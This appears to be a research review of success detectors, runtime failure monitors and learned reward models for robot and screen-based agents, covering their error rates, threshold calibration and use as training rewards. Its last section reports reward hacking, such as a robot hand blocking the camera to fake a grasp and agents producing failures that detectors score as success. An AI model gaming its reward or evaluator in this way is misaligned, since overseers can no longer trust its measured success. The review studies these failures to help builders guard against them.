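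A common way to avoid stopping on a false positive is to require several positive answers in a row. If each check has a 5% chance of a false positive and errors are independent, the chance of two in a row somewhere in 20 checks is about 4%, and the chance of three in a row is about 0.2%. This rule delays stopping slightly, and the delay is longer if the detector often misses finished tasks.

Errors on neighbouring frames are rarely independent, though. If a gripper hides the gap between a peg and its hole, it probably still hides it half a second later. Suppose the detector is still wrong 5% of the time overall, but a wrong "yes" is followed by another wrong "yes" 80% of the time:

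| Rule for stopping | Chance of a false stop, independent errors | Chance of a false stop, errors that persist |
|---|---|---|
| One "yes" | 64% | 22% |
| Two in a row | 4% | 18% |

When errors persist from one check to the next, they cluster, so fewer attempts contain any error. But requiring a second "yes" then barely helps, because the second one repeats the first mistake. Waiting longer between checks or using a different camera should help more, since either gives the detector new evidence.

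### Monitors that read the robot's own plans

Navasardyan and colleagues distinguish detectors that judge a recording from monitors that use signals inside the robot's control program, such as its planned movements or internal activations. A recording can come from any robot, but such a monitor works only with the program it was built for. Most of these monitors look for failure, so in their papers a "false positive" is a successful attempt that the monitor flags. Elsewhere in this report, a false positive is a failed attempt judged successful, so a flagged success is called a false alarm below.

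Agia and colleagues' monitor, Sentinel, looks for two kinds of failure with two separate methods. One is erratic behaviour, such as hesitating between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. The robot's control program plans a sequence of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again, so each new plan overlaps with the previous one. Sentinel compares the two over the overlap. A single pair of plans could differ by chance, since both sides of the obstacle may be fine, so Sentinel draws many plans each time and measures the distance D between the two sets. The score is a running total,

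η = D₁ + D₂ + … + D_t,

and Sentinel raises an alarm when η passes a threshold.

In the other kind of failure, the robot's plans agree with each other even though it puts an object in the wrong place or stands still. Sentinel uses the VLM that watches the video to detect these cases.

On the box-closing task, where failures were mostly erratic, comparing plans caught 99% of failures and falsely flagged 6% of successes. The VLM caught 77% of failures and falsely flagged 9% of successes. In tests where most failures were not erratic, comparing plans caught only 44%, while the two methods together caught 93%. But the combination raises an alarm whenever either method does, so it also raises more false alarms. On the box-closing task, it flagged 13% of successes and was less accurate overall than comparing plans alone (91% against 96%).

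Agia and colleagues also tested Sentinel on a real robot that pushed a chair. It caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successes. With only ten attempts of each kind, one different result would have changed either rate by ten percentage points.

*SAFE* (2025) gets its signal from the activations of vision-language-action models, which are built on VLMs and turn images and an instruction into robot movements. In a plot of one such model's activations, failing attempts gathered in the same region even when the tasks were different. In one attempt, the activations moved into that region after the robot dropped a pot.

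A small network uses the robot model's activations at each step to compute a failure score. It trains on both successes and failures, and a person only has to label how each attempt ended, not when it went wrong. Across four simulated settings, its AUROC was about 0.81 on tasks from its training data and 0.78 on new ones, where the best simpler method reached 0.74. Its larger advantage may be speed, because it adds less than a millisecond per step. Monitors that compare several sampled plans are slower on these large models. Drawing ten plans instead of one made π₀ take 1.5 times as long and π₀-FAST 2.2 times as long.

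### Setting the threshold from successful runs

The score needs a threshold, but builders often have few failures to base it on. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from successes alone. In the simplest version, the builder collects enough successful attempts by the robot, records the highest score each one reached, and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of those peaks exceed it.

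With 19 successes, for example, the builder could set the threshold at the highest of the 19 peaks. If a new successful attempt comes from the same conditions, its peak is equally likely to hold any rank among the 20, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the highest. This limits false alarms to 5%.

Because the calculation uses each attempt's peak, the 5% applies to the whole attempt, however often the monitor checks and whether or not errors on neighbouring frames are correlated.

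The number of successful attempts limits how low a false alarm rate can be guaranteed. Agia and colleagues had 50 successful attempts per task in simulation but only ten on the real robot. With ten, even setting the threshold at the highest peak can only guarantee a false alarm rate of at most about 9%, or 1 in 11.

*SAFE* varies the threshold over time because scores normally rise and fall during an attempt. At time t, the threshold is μ_t + h_t, where μ_t is the average score of successful attempts at that time and h_t is a margin. A single crossing at any time counts as an alarm. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses the same kind of time-varying threshold to estimate when a failure began.

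These thresholds guarantee a limit on how often the monitor raises an alarm during successful attempts. They don't guarantee that it will catch failures, since a monitor that never raised an alarm would also meet that limit.

### Catching failures early costs false alarms

A monitor that raises an alarm only at the last moment can be very accurate, but the alarm comes too late to prevent the failure. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores monitors on both accuracy and how early the alarm comes. A correct alarm 30% of the way through the allowed time earns 0.7 points instead of 1.

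FIPER is a monitor that needs no examples of failure and combines two signals. The first is how unfamiliar the camera images are. FIPER measures this with a small network that has learned to predict another network's output on successful attempts, and whose predictions are poor on anything new. The second is how much the control program's sampled movements vary. FIPER raises an alarm only when both signals are high, because a robot can often cope with a situation that is merely unfamiliar.

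Each signal is a sum over the most recent steps. When Römer and colleagues used only the current step, monitors flagged most successful attempts. When they summed over the whole attempt, as Sentinel does, alarms came late. Failed attempts usually last longer than successful ones, so a running total partly measures elapsed time.

The table shows averages over five tasks, three simulated and two real. A constant threshold and a conformal band each cover the whole attempt, while the last type is calculated separately at each moment from the chosen share of successful scores.

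| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes left alone | Time of alarm, as share of the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals are high | Constant | 59% | 87% | 45% |
| Both signals are high | Conformal band | 72% | 84% | 47% |
| Both signals are high | Separate at each moment | 91% | 65% | 30% |
| Either signal is high | Constant | 93% | 43% | 20% |
| Either signal is high | Conformal band | 98% | 18% | 8% |
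| Either signal is high | Separate at each moment | 100% | 5% | 2% |

Using a separate threshold for each moment brings back the problem of repeated checks. If 5% of successful attempts lie above the threshold at each moment, many more will lie above it at some moment. Römer and colleagues set the share between 1% and 10%, but with these thresholds FIPER flagged 35% of successes when it required both signals and 95% when either was enough. Their headline results, a balanced accuracy of 78% with alarms 30% of the way through, come from the version with separate thresholds that requires both signals. They state that the false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover this version.

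Even the conformal band raised false alarms on 16% of successes, above the maximum rate the researchers had set. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because some test successes came from conditions they had deliberately changed. They also used the same successful attempts to train the image signal and to set the thresholds, though strictly the two steps should use separate data.

As with false positives, the harm from a 35% false alarm rate depends on how often the robot succeeds. If it succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts, FIPER would stop about 32 good attempts and catch 9 of the 10 failures, so more than three quarters of its alarms would be wrong. If it succeeds in only 50, FIPER would raise about 46 correct alarms and 18 false ones.

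### When the calibration runs no longer match

The guarantee holds only if new attempts come from the same conditions as the successful attempts used to set the threshold. New lighting or a cluttered table can raise the scores of attempts that go on to succeed, causing false alarms. Failing attempts can also keep low scores, so the monitor misses them.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to make *SAFE* work better under changed conditions. They added distracting objects or reworded the instructions, ran the robot again, and used these attempts to train the failure score and set the threshold. They tested the result on a real robot arm with clutter, new objects, new tasks, different lighting and changed starting positions.

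They measured F1, with failures as the cases to find, and averaged it over nine threshold settings from cautious to very sensitive:

| Control program on the real robot | Always predicting failure | *SAFE* | *SAFECAST* |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π₀-FAST | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The additional attempts helped with both programs and in simulation. With π₀, though, both monitors scored below a rule that calls every attempt a failure. That rule does well on F1 when most attempts fail, but it is useless in practice because it would stop every attempt at the start. The monitors' average also includes settings that no builder would choose, so a carefully tuned monitor might do better. Rajaprakash and colleagues also report areas under a curve for these monitors, but they compute them over only the nine settings, which gives the always-failure rule 0 instead of the usual 0.5.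 Those figures can't be compared with *SAFE*'s AUROC.

Rajaprakash and colleagues found that a failure score trained entirely in simulation, with a threshold set on real attempts, worked better than one trained and calibrated on the small set of real attempts alone. This could save builders some work. But they acknowledge that performance may still drop under changes that no one thought to include, and that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee.

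### What a wrong stop costs, and how long a verdict may take

Stopping a good attempt wastes the work done so far and may call a person over for nothing. Letting a failing attempt continue wastes time as well, and it can break something. If C_stop is the cost of stopping a good attempt and C_run the cost of letting a failing one continue, stopping is cheaper on average when the probability of failure is above

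C_stop / (C_stop + C_run).

If stopping needlessly and continuing wrongly each waste a minute, the robot should stop when failure is more likely than not. If continuing wrongly could instead break a glass and take half an hour to clean up, the robot should stop when the probability of failure reaches about 3%. These thresholds require accurate probabilities, and RoboJev's became much less accurate on unfamiliar robots. In training, stopping early also changes what the agent learns, so the consequences of each mistake are different.

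Agia and colleagues choose a detection method for each type of failure based on how urgent it is. Their VLM, GPT-4o, took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is far too long when a robot is about to hit something, so the fast comparison of plans handles erratic movement. A robot that stands still or drifts off course can usually wait for the VLM.

A detector that checks between steps has more time to answer, but the delays add up. Guardian takes 4.3 seconds to reason in writing, so a robot that waits for it to check the plan and each of five steps stands idle for about 26 seconds. Without written reasoning, the six checks take about 4 seconds in total, but the version trained without reasoning completed 74 of 120 attempts on the real robot, compared with 82 for the version that reasons. RoboJev could answer almost four times a second, though a builder who ran it that often would need a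 rule for combining the answers.

Web and desktop agents can usually use a slower check, because a page or document mostly stays the same while the detector runs. But if the agent can't undo an action, such as paying for an order or sending a message, the detector has to judge the action before the agent takes it, based on the filled-in form and without seeing the result.

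## Can a detector's verdicts train a better agent?

Robots have improved a lot after training on a learned detector's verdicts, in one experiment from 20% success to 85%. In the few experiments that made the comparison, the gains were usually somewhat smaller than with a person's verdicts or a simulator's own reward. The evidence for agents that work on screens is more limited and harder to interpret.

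A builder can use the verdicts for filtering or for reinforcement learning. With filtering, the agent trains only on the attempts the detector accepts. With reinforcement learning, the agent also learns to avoid whatever led to a rejection, and it usually keeps making new attempts as it improves.

### Training on the accepted attempts

Filtering helps by raising the share of successes in the training data. In terms of odds, the precision formula becomes very short:

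odds of success among accepted attempts = odds among all attempts × TPR / FPR.

The GPT-4o judge in *AgentRewardBench* accepts successful attempts about six times as often as failed ones (TPR / FPR ≈ 6). If an agent succeeds only 5% of the time, about a quarter of the attempts this judge accepts for training would be successes, compared with about 70% of those it accepts in the benchmark. Filtering therefore leaves the largest share of failures in the training data of the weakest agents.

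Low recall does less harm than low precision. It makes the training set smaller, and the builder can compensate by running more attempts, unless the detector keeps rejecting one particular way of succeeding. Running more attempts doesn't fix low precision, because it doesn't lower the share of failures among the accepted attempts.

In 2023, Du and colleagues used a fine-tuned Flamingo model to filter recordings, keeping those that showed a given gear task succeeding, and trained a robot to imitate only those. The resulting control programs succeeded in 55% to 75% of attempts, with 20 attempts per task.

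They also compared two detectors on inserting the large gear. Balanced accuracy on this task was 95.0% for Flamingo and 99.1% for the purpose-built detector. In a harder test, in which other gears could already be in place, the robot succeeded in 30 of 100 attempts after training on the recordings Flamingo selected, and in 33 after training on the other detector's selection. That difference could easily be chance. Both detectors were very accurate here, though, and the recordings were human demonstrations of six tasks, so the filter probably mostly had to pick out the right task, which is easier than telling a robot's near misses from its successes.

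Web-agent projects have filtered training data with much less accurate judges. NNetNav used one to select synthetic demonstrations for training a browser agent. At the precision that judge had in *AgentRewardBench*, almost half of the selected attempts would be failures, though NNetNav's own data may have had a different mix of successes and failures.

A softer version of filtering gives better attempts more weight. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, recorded 60 attempts by a robot control program on each of four tasks. A VLM estimated the progress in up to ten frames from each attempt, and the attempt's score was the average of the three highest estimates. They duplicated the high-scoring attempts in the training data, cut medium-scoring ones off shortly after their best moment, and discarded the rest. They did this once with scores from the general model Qwen3-VL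 and once with scores from a version they had fine-tuned to estimate progress.

| Task | Before | After training on the general model's scores | After training on the fine-tuned model's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 23 of 60 | 27 of 60 | 34 of 60 |
| Stack a can on a cube | 26 of 60 | 19 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
| Open a drawer | 28 of 60 | 11 of 60 | 37 of 60 |
| Pull a tissue from a box | 5 of 60 | 57 of 60 | 53 of 60 |

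The fine-tuned model's scores improved the robot's performance on all four tasks. The general model's scores greatly improved its performance on the tissue task but made it much worse at opening the drawer, so training on attempts selected by a poor detector can be worse than no further training. The experiment doesn't include a robot trained on attempts selected by a person, which would have shown how much the remaining errors in the scores reduced performance.

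Liang and colleagues used ROBOMETER, their detector trained on comparisons, to search a collection of unlabelled recordings of a two-armed robot doing many different things. For each instruction, ROBOMETER retrieved the 100 most suitable clips, and they fine-tuned an existing robot control model on them. The robot then succeeded at stirring a pot and opening a drawer 4.5 times as often, on average, as with the best other retrieval method. The other methods also found mostly relevant clips, but more of them showed clumsy or failed attempts. A filter for imitation therefore has to judge how well the robot did the task, which is harder than recognising which task it was doing.

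### Using the verdict as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a detector that makes many mistakes can still train an agent to succeed more often. Suppose the detector gives a reward of 1 to attempts it accepts and 0 to the rest, and its error rates don't depend on the agent's behaviour. The average reward is then the measured success rate, which rises with the true rate if the detector accepts a larger share of successes than of failures. An agent that maximises its reward therefore also maximises its true success rate.

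A detector's errors slow learning because they multiply every measured improvement in success rate by TPR − FPR. The number of attempts needed to tell an improvement from chance therefore grows with 1/(TPR − FPR)². With a TPR of 80%, an FPR of 20% and an agent that succeeds about half the time, it takes about 2.8 times as many attempts as with perfect verdicts. The extra attempts may be acceptable in a simulator, but they are hard to collect on a real robot.

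In an extreme case, WebRL's judge accepted only one of 321 desktop attempts. An agent trained on its verdicts would get a reward of 0 for nearly every attempt and learn almost nothing.

*RoboReward* tests which kind of verdict makes the best reward, using three simulated tasks where the simulator provides the exact outcome. It fine-tunes three copies of the same VLM, one to predict success or failure, one to predict progress as a continuous number, and one to predict progress on a scale from 1 to 5. A robot that can already do the tasks to some extent then continues training on each model's predictions.

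Both kinds of progress score worked nearly as well as the simulator's own signal, while the learned success-or-failure verdict worked clearly worse. The simulator's signal was also binary, so a binary reward can work well if it is accurate. The learned verdict may do worse because its mistakes are larger. If a progress model scores a finished task slightly too low, the robot still gets most of the credit, but if a success detector marks the task as failed, the robot gets none. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

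### A real arm with three sources of reward

*RoboReward* then trained a real WidowX arm to put a toy monkey on a towel and to pull out a drawer. The arm was controlled by a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it into a movement. The training algorithm, DSRL, keeps that model unchanged and learns which noise to feed it. Each training run lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per attempt.

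In one condition, a person gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. In the other two, a model scored each finished attempt from 1 to 5. The models were the 8-billion-parameter RoboReward and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which had no extra training for these tasks.

| Source of reward | Monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
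| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each figure comes from only 20 trials. Ten successes in 20 are compatible with a true success rate from about 30% to 70%, and 15 in 20 with one from about 53% to 89%. The improvement with RoboReward is too large to be chance. It is less certain that RoboReward does worse than the person's rewards, especially on the drawer, where the two results differ by two successes. These ranges reflect only chance variation between test trials, and repeating the training might also change the success rates.

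RoboReward had an advantage over Gemini because its training data included 3,826 examples from WidowX arms, though none from these two settings. This fits the earlier evidence that fine-tuning a detector helps most on robots in its training data.

One of Gemini's mistakes may explain why the robot barely improved on the monkey task. In one attempt, the arm held the monkey above the towel without putting it down. Gemini gave the attempt 5 out of 5, so the robot could not have scored higher by letting go. When asked to describe the video, Gemini wrongly described the gripper placing the toy on the cloth.

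### Rewards during the attempt

All of these rewards arrive at the end of the attempt, so the training algorithm has to infer which movements led to them. ROBOMETER scores every frame, so it can provide rewards during the attempt. Liang and colleagues used it to train π₀, an existing robot control model, with DSRL. ROBOMETER determined when each attempt was over, and people only had to put the objects back.

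The success rate for putting a bowl on a table rose from 20% to 85% in about 45 minutes. It rose to 55% when the 4-billion-parameter RoboReward model supplied the reward. In a second task, the robot had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on, and the detector decided when to move on to the lid. Training with ROBOMETER raised success from 20% to 70%, while training with RoboReward left it at 20%. Each of these success rates also comes from 20 trials.

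Liang and colleagues report that RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object. Because the score served as both the reward and the signal to stop, this ended the attempt too early and reinforced the robot's mistake. However, RoboReward had been trained to score finished attempts, and here it had to judge unfinished ones. The comparison therefore shows which model suits this way of training better, but it isn't a fair test of how well each judges a completed task.

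A test in simulation better isolates the effect of the reward. Liang and colleagues trained robots on two tasks with three versions of their detector (progress only, progress plus comparisons, and both plus failed attempts), and repeated each run five times. Robots learned fastest with the full version. They needed a quarter to half as much practice as with the simulator's true success signal, which came only at the end of each attempt. So robots can learn faster from an imperfect reward given throughout an attempt than from a perfect one given only at the end. With enough practice, robots trained on the true signal also came close to 100% success.

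Per-frame scores also help when the robot can learn only from a fixed set of recordings. Liang and colleagues trained an SO-101 arm on two tasks using a mixture of good and sloppy demonstrations. Training with ROBOMETER's scores led to success rates 2.4 times as high, on average, as those from the best alternative. RoboReward's scores worked about as well as rewarding success alone, partly because RoboReward often gave sloppy attempts high scores.

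Wu and colleagues found much smaller gains. They fine-tuned three separate reward models from Qwen3-VL, one to estimate progress, one to judge whether the task was complete, and one to say which of two frames was closer to the goal. They then used each model to continue training a robot control program on simulated tasks that the reward models had not seen:

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 55.6% |
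| The simulator's own reward | 60.7% |
| Wu and colleagues' progress model | 58.9% |
| Wu and colleagues' completion model | 57.0% |
| Wu and colleagues' comparison model | 56.6% |
| All three added together | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-VL, prompted to judge completion | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-VL, prompted to estimate progress | 54.4% |
| ROBOMETER | 57.4% |
| RoboReward 8B | 53.4% |
| *TOPReward* | 51.1% |

Even the simulator's own reward added only five points, so a good detector had little room to stand out. The differences are also close to the noise. Five evaluations of the starting program had a standard deviation of 3.3 points, and Wu and colleagues trained only one program per reward. The progress model probably helped a little, and some rewards probably made the robot worse. Adding the three signals together didn't help, perhaps because their scales don't match.

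In the experiments with RoboReward, ROBOMETER and Wu and colleagues' models, each team's own reward model outperformed the other learned ones it tested. The teams used different robots, tasks and ways of feeding the scores into training, and each chose a set-up that suited its model, so these results don't give builders a general ranking.

Speed also limits how often a detector can give a reward. Wu and colleagues' progress model took 0.36 seconds per answer, so they queried it every ten steps and reused the score in between. Querying it twice as often brought no benefit. Their comparison model wrote out its reasoning and took about seven seconds, too slow for frequent rewards.

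### Agents on phones and computers

Lv and colleagues trace online reinforcement learning for screen-based agents to DigiRL, a 2024 project that trained a phone agent in live Android environments with a VLM as the judge. WebRL then extended the approach to web tasks.

*MobileRL* (2025) uses a learned judge where scripts are missing. AndroidLab, a set of phone tasks, has scripts to check its test tasks but not its training tasks. The researchers collected attempts, had strong commercial VLMs judge each one, and took the majority of three verdicts as its label. They fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on several thousand of these attempts and used its verdicts as the reward. The model was right on 86% of 1,000 attempts with verified labels. That figure is probably slightly too high, because the researchers used the same attempts to choose the best version of the model.

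The agent trained on AndroidLab and AndroidWorld at the same time, and AndroidWorld's rewards came from scripts. Its progress on AndroidWorld was smoother, which the researchers attribute to the more accurate rewards. This is plausible because random errors in the reward make learning noisier, but the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways. A cleaner test would be to train the same agent on the same tasks twice, once with rewards from the scripts and once with rewards from the judge.

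Measuring the gain from such training requires a check that played no part in the agent's reward, such as AndroidLab's test scripts. *SEAgent* (2025) trained an agent to operate a desktop computer using a reward model that scored each step, then measured its success on OSWorld, where scripts inspect the result. *SEAgent* reports strong performance after training, although some of the results combine specialist agents trained separately for each program. The researchers also compared candidate reward models on OSWorld tasks before training the agent. If they used those results to choose the reward model, the choice may have favoured the benchmark they later reported.

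The cost of running a judge matters more in training because the agent makes so many attempts. *VeriCUA*'s offline judge used about 350,000 tokens per recording, so judging 100,000 attempts would take about 35 billion. *OSReward* (2026), which introduced the human-labelled recordings used to test *VeriCUA*'s judge, concludes that the judges that hold up on hard cases are far too expensive for training. It instead trains smaller open models, with a training stage aimed at the most common error, accepting incomplete tasks. It reports that these models match commercial judges at a small fraction of the cost of the strongest ones. That is promising, but it doesn't show how much an agent would gain from training on the verdicts.

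Other builders check success with scripts instead of judges. Lv and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter agent on nearly 3,000 generated desktop tasks, each with its own script, and it scored 68.7% on OSWorld. The best earlier open model in their comparison, the much larger Kimi K2.5, scored 63.3%. They didn't train the same agent with a judge, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the scripts.

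Their method does show another way in which a judge's errors could harm training. It makes several attempts at each task and rewards each one relative to the others, so the agent learns nothing from a task if every attempt gets the same verdict. Lv and colleagues therefore remove tasks that the agent solves less than about 10% or more than about 90% of the time, and mostly choose tasks with a success rate near 50% from the rest. The WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o accepted 45% of failures in one test set. At that rate, a task that the agent never solves would appear to have a success rate of about 45%, and the training system would pick it as nearly ideal practice.

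### How accurate does a reward need to be?

None of these experiments gives a minimum accuracy for a detector. The most direct evidence comes from *RoboReward*, which took a reward model before training and at different stages of training, and used each version to train a robot in simulation. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the robot's final success rate was 0.83.

Accuracy here means a low average error on the 1-to-5 scale, so the result doesn't show what share of attempts a success detector must judge correctly. Most of the models were also versions of one model, tested on the robot and tasks they had trained on. All measures of quality tend to improve together under those conditions, so a builder who compares unrelated models may find a weaker link.

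Wu and colleagues' progress model was a useful reward despite its large average error. On a scale from 0 to 1, its estimates were off by 0.302 on average. If the eleven possible labels were equally common in the test, a program that always answered 0.5 would have had an error of only 0.273, but it would be useless as a reward because it gives everything the same score. The progress model ranked the frames well. On attempts by the starting control program, its AUROC against the simulator's record of success was 0.874, compared with 0.660 for the completion model, which also helped the robot less.

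Liang and colleagues' simulated experiment supports this reading. The three versions of their detector differed mainly in the gap between the final scores of successes and failures, as they had on recordings outside their training data. The gaps were 0.11, 0.22 and 0.46, and the robots learned fastest with the version that had the widest gap. A reward needs to separate the agent's good attempts from its bad ones, and the exact scores matter much less.

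How the errors are distributed matters too. A detector that is wrong on a random 20% of attempts slows training, but the agent still improves. A detector that is wrong on only 5% can do more harm if its errors all come from accepting attempts in which the gripper picks up the wrong object, because the agent is then reliably rewarded for that mistake. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two, so a builder has to check which failures the detector accepts, using attempts by the agent to be trained.

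That check can go out of date because the agent behaves differently after training. Wu and colleagues tested their unchanged reward models again on a total of 80 attempts by the trained control programs. The progress model's AUROC rose from 0.874 to 0.950 and the completion model's from 0.660 to 0.795, which they attribute to the trained robot reaching successful states more often. But the training was short and raised success by only a few points, so the robots had little opportunity to find behaviour that the models misjudged.

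## What happens when an agent is trained against its own detector?

Training on a detector's verdicts can improve an agent as long as the detector's mistakes are roughly random. But the detector consistently scores some failures as successes, and an agent that produces one of these failures is rewarded for repeating it.

### When wrong verdicts do little harm

When each accepted attempt pays 1 and each rejected one pays 0, an agent's average reward is its measured success rate. For an agent with a true success rate of p, that is

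E[r] = TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · p.

The average reward is linear in p, the agent's true success rate. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, an agent that succeeds 40% of the time scores 0.42, one that succeeds 50% of the time scores 0.50, and a perfect one scores 0.90. A 10-point increase in true success adds only 8 points of reward, but the better agent still scores higher.

In this formula, raising the FPR by 10 points flattens the line as much as lowering the TPR by 10 points.

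All of this assumes that the detector's error rates depend only on whether the attempt succeeded, not on how it failed. In practice, a detector may reject nearly every dropped peg and accept most pegs that rest on the edge of the hole. If failures of kind k make up a share w_k of all attempts, and the detector accepts a fraction f_k of them, the average reward is

E[r] = TPR · p + Σ_k w_k f_k.

The agent can now raise its reward through the second term without succeeding more often. An agent that always fails, but in a way that this detector accepts 60% of the time, scores 0.60, while the agent that succeeds in 40% of its attempts scores 0.42. An agent with ordinary failures would have to succeed 62.5% of the time to score 0.60.

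A perfect agent would still score 0.90, which is more than the accepted failure scores. The agent learns the failure anyway because it can often learn to hold its gripper near an object long before it can pick the object up. Failures that the detector accepts more than 90% of the time are worse, because they score higher than perfect performance and training would pull even a skilled agent away from the task.

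### How training finds the detector's mistakes

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on a reward function learned from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead moved its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. This fooled the people comparing the clips, and the reward function learned from their choices. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

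The robot learned the trick by trying many movements, and training reinforced the ones that people preferred. A failure that the detector accepts as a success can be so rare at first that tests miss it. If it accounts for one in 1,000 failures, a test set of 100 failures has a 90% chance of containing none.

A common approximation of reinforcement learning shows how a rare behaviour spreads. Each update multiplies the share of a behaviour by a factor that grows with its reward:

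new share ∝ old share × e^(r/β),

where a smaller β allows a larger change per update. In the table, β is 0.25 and the detector accepts 90% of successes, 10% of ordinary failures and 60% of lookalikes, meaning failures that resemble success. The starting shares are invented.

| Agent | Successes | Ordinary failures | Lookalikes | Share of failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some skill, before training | 40% | 58% | 2% | 12% |
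| Some skill, after one update | 93% | 5.5% | 1.4% | 20% |
| No skill, before training | 0% | 98% | 2% | 11% |
| No skill, after three updates | 0% | 11% | 89% | 55% |

The agent with some skill improves a lot because its successes earn more reward than failures that look like successes. The agent with no skill has no successes to repeat, so it learns to produce those failures. Real training is slower and messier, but an agent's starting skill should matter a great deal.

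The detector also gets worse at judging an agent's failures when the agent is improving as its builder intended. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) reports this pattern in agents trained on the true outcome, which gain nothing by fooling the detector. As the agent improved, the detector accepted fewer failures in total but a larger share of those that remained, probably because training removes the obvious failures first. A rising false positive rate therefore doesn't prove that an agent is exploiting its detector. The paper also summarises CriticHack, an earlier robot study that trained on a visual reward instead and explained its results by the same kind of change in the mix of failures. In that study, failures involving the wrong object became more common even as the success rate rose.

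*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) measured a detector on a robot's own attempts throughout training in simulation. The detector's recall stayed near 98% and its precision above about 85%, but its false positive rate grew to about 35%. Precision can stay this high while the detector accepts about a third of failures if the robot succeeds about two thirds of the time. The paper also describes a late collapse in precision, which did not occur in this run.

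### Robots that start with no skill

Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, trained robots on 40 tasks, such as opening a faucet, pressing a button and inserting a pipe, in four simulators and on a real arm. The robots started from random movements and learned only from a model's running estimate of their progress, without demonstrations, success labels or a true reward.

SOLE-R1 is a reward model fine-tuned from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. At each moment, it writes down what has changed since the last one and gives a progress score between −100 and 100. In a comparison by its developers, robots trained on SOLE-R1's scores reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks, compared with 7 tasks for robots trained on GPT-5's scores and 5 for those trained on Gemini's. Robots trained with specialised models that score progress without written reasoning, including ROBOMETER and RoboReward,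 had almost no success outside one simulator.

ROBOMETER's builders had successfully used it to train a real arm, but that arm started with a control program that already succeeded sometimes. If starting skill matters as much as the table suggests, it could explain why the two results differ. The experiments also used different robots, tasks and training algorithms, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

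To find out why training failed, Schroeder and colleagues compared the highest progress each model reported with the highest reward the simulator gave. On many of the tasks where robots trained on rewards from GPT-5 or Gemini failed, the model reported high progress while true success stayed near zero, which is reward exploitation. When training on rewards from SOLE-R1 failed, its progress scores were usually low, correctly reflecting the robot's failure, but they were too flat or noisy for the robot to learn from.

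The researchers also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and assigned each failure to one main error:

| Main error by the model | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Couldn't tell the object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Gave credit for looking close to the goal | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
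| Reported a success that the images contradicted | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

The general models sometimes mistook a hidden object for a lifted one, or a nearby gripper for a grasp. Robots then learned to arrange the scene to produce these mistakes, much as the simulated hand did in 2017.

Written reasoning and realistic failures in the training data seem to protect against different problems. Without written reasoning, SOLE-R1's scores became flatter and robots learned less, but the robots did not exploit the scores much more. Exploitation increased substantially when the researchers removed the realistic failures, which they had made by inserting random movements into simulated demonstrations. That version still trained on partly reversed videos, which show a robot undoing its work but not one hovering beside a handle it never pulls.

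The reward design may also have encouraged exploitation. The robot's reward at each moment is the progress score itself, so the robot keeps receiving high reward for as long as it holds a pose that the model overrates. Rewarding changes in the score instead would remove the reward for holding the pose. Schroeder and colleagues tried a method of this kind, potential-based reward shaping, but concluded that the plain score was sufficient.

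### Rewriting the instruction

A robot can also exploit a yes-or-no verdict. In one experiment in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, a simulated arm had to put a nut on a peg, and Qwen3-VL judged at every step whether it had done so. Across five training runs, the reward rose while true success stayed at zero.

The paper's remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the task instruction without changing the model. A second VLM proposes a new instruction based on a successful demonstration with the correct answer for each frame, the detector's current error rates, and five clips that the detector misjudged. For example, the original instruction for placing a can required only that the can end up in its container. The new one also requires the can to sit stably in a compartment and the gripper to have released it and stopped moving.

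Software tests each proposal on clips cut from 3 to 10 demonstrations, one clip ending at every frame, and keeps it if it improves

(1 − FPR) + 0.01 · TPR.

Successes carry so little weight that the score depends almost entirely on avoiding false positives. An instruction that makes the detector reject everything therefore scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, and the search rarely recovers from it, so the researchers run the search ten times and keep the best result.

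The table shows the error rates for four simulated tasks before and after the rewriting. The last column is the slope of the reward line, TPR − FPR.

| Task | Finished clips accepted | Unfinished clips accepted | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a can | 100% → 68.8% | 26.1% → 0% | 0.74 → 0.69 |
| Fit a square nut on a peg | 33.3% → 6.7% | 1.4% → 0% | 0.32 → 0.07 |
| Put a nut on a peg | 0.6% → 14.9% | 5.3% → 0% | −0.05 → 0.15 |
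| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 41.3% | 0% → 0% | 0 → 0.41 |

In the third task, the original instruction gave a negative slope, so a robot would have received more reward for leaving the nut unfinished. In the fourth, the detector accepted nothing, so the robot had nothing to learn from.

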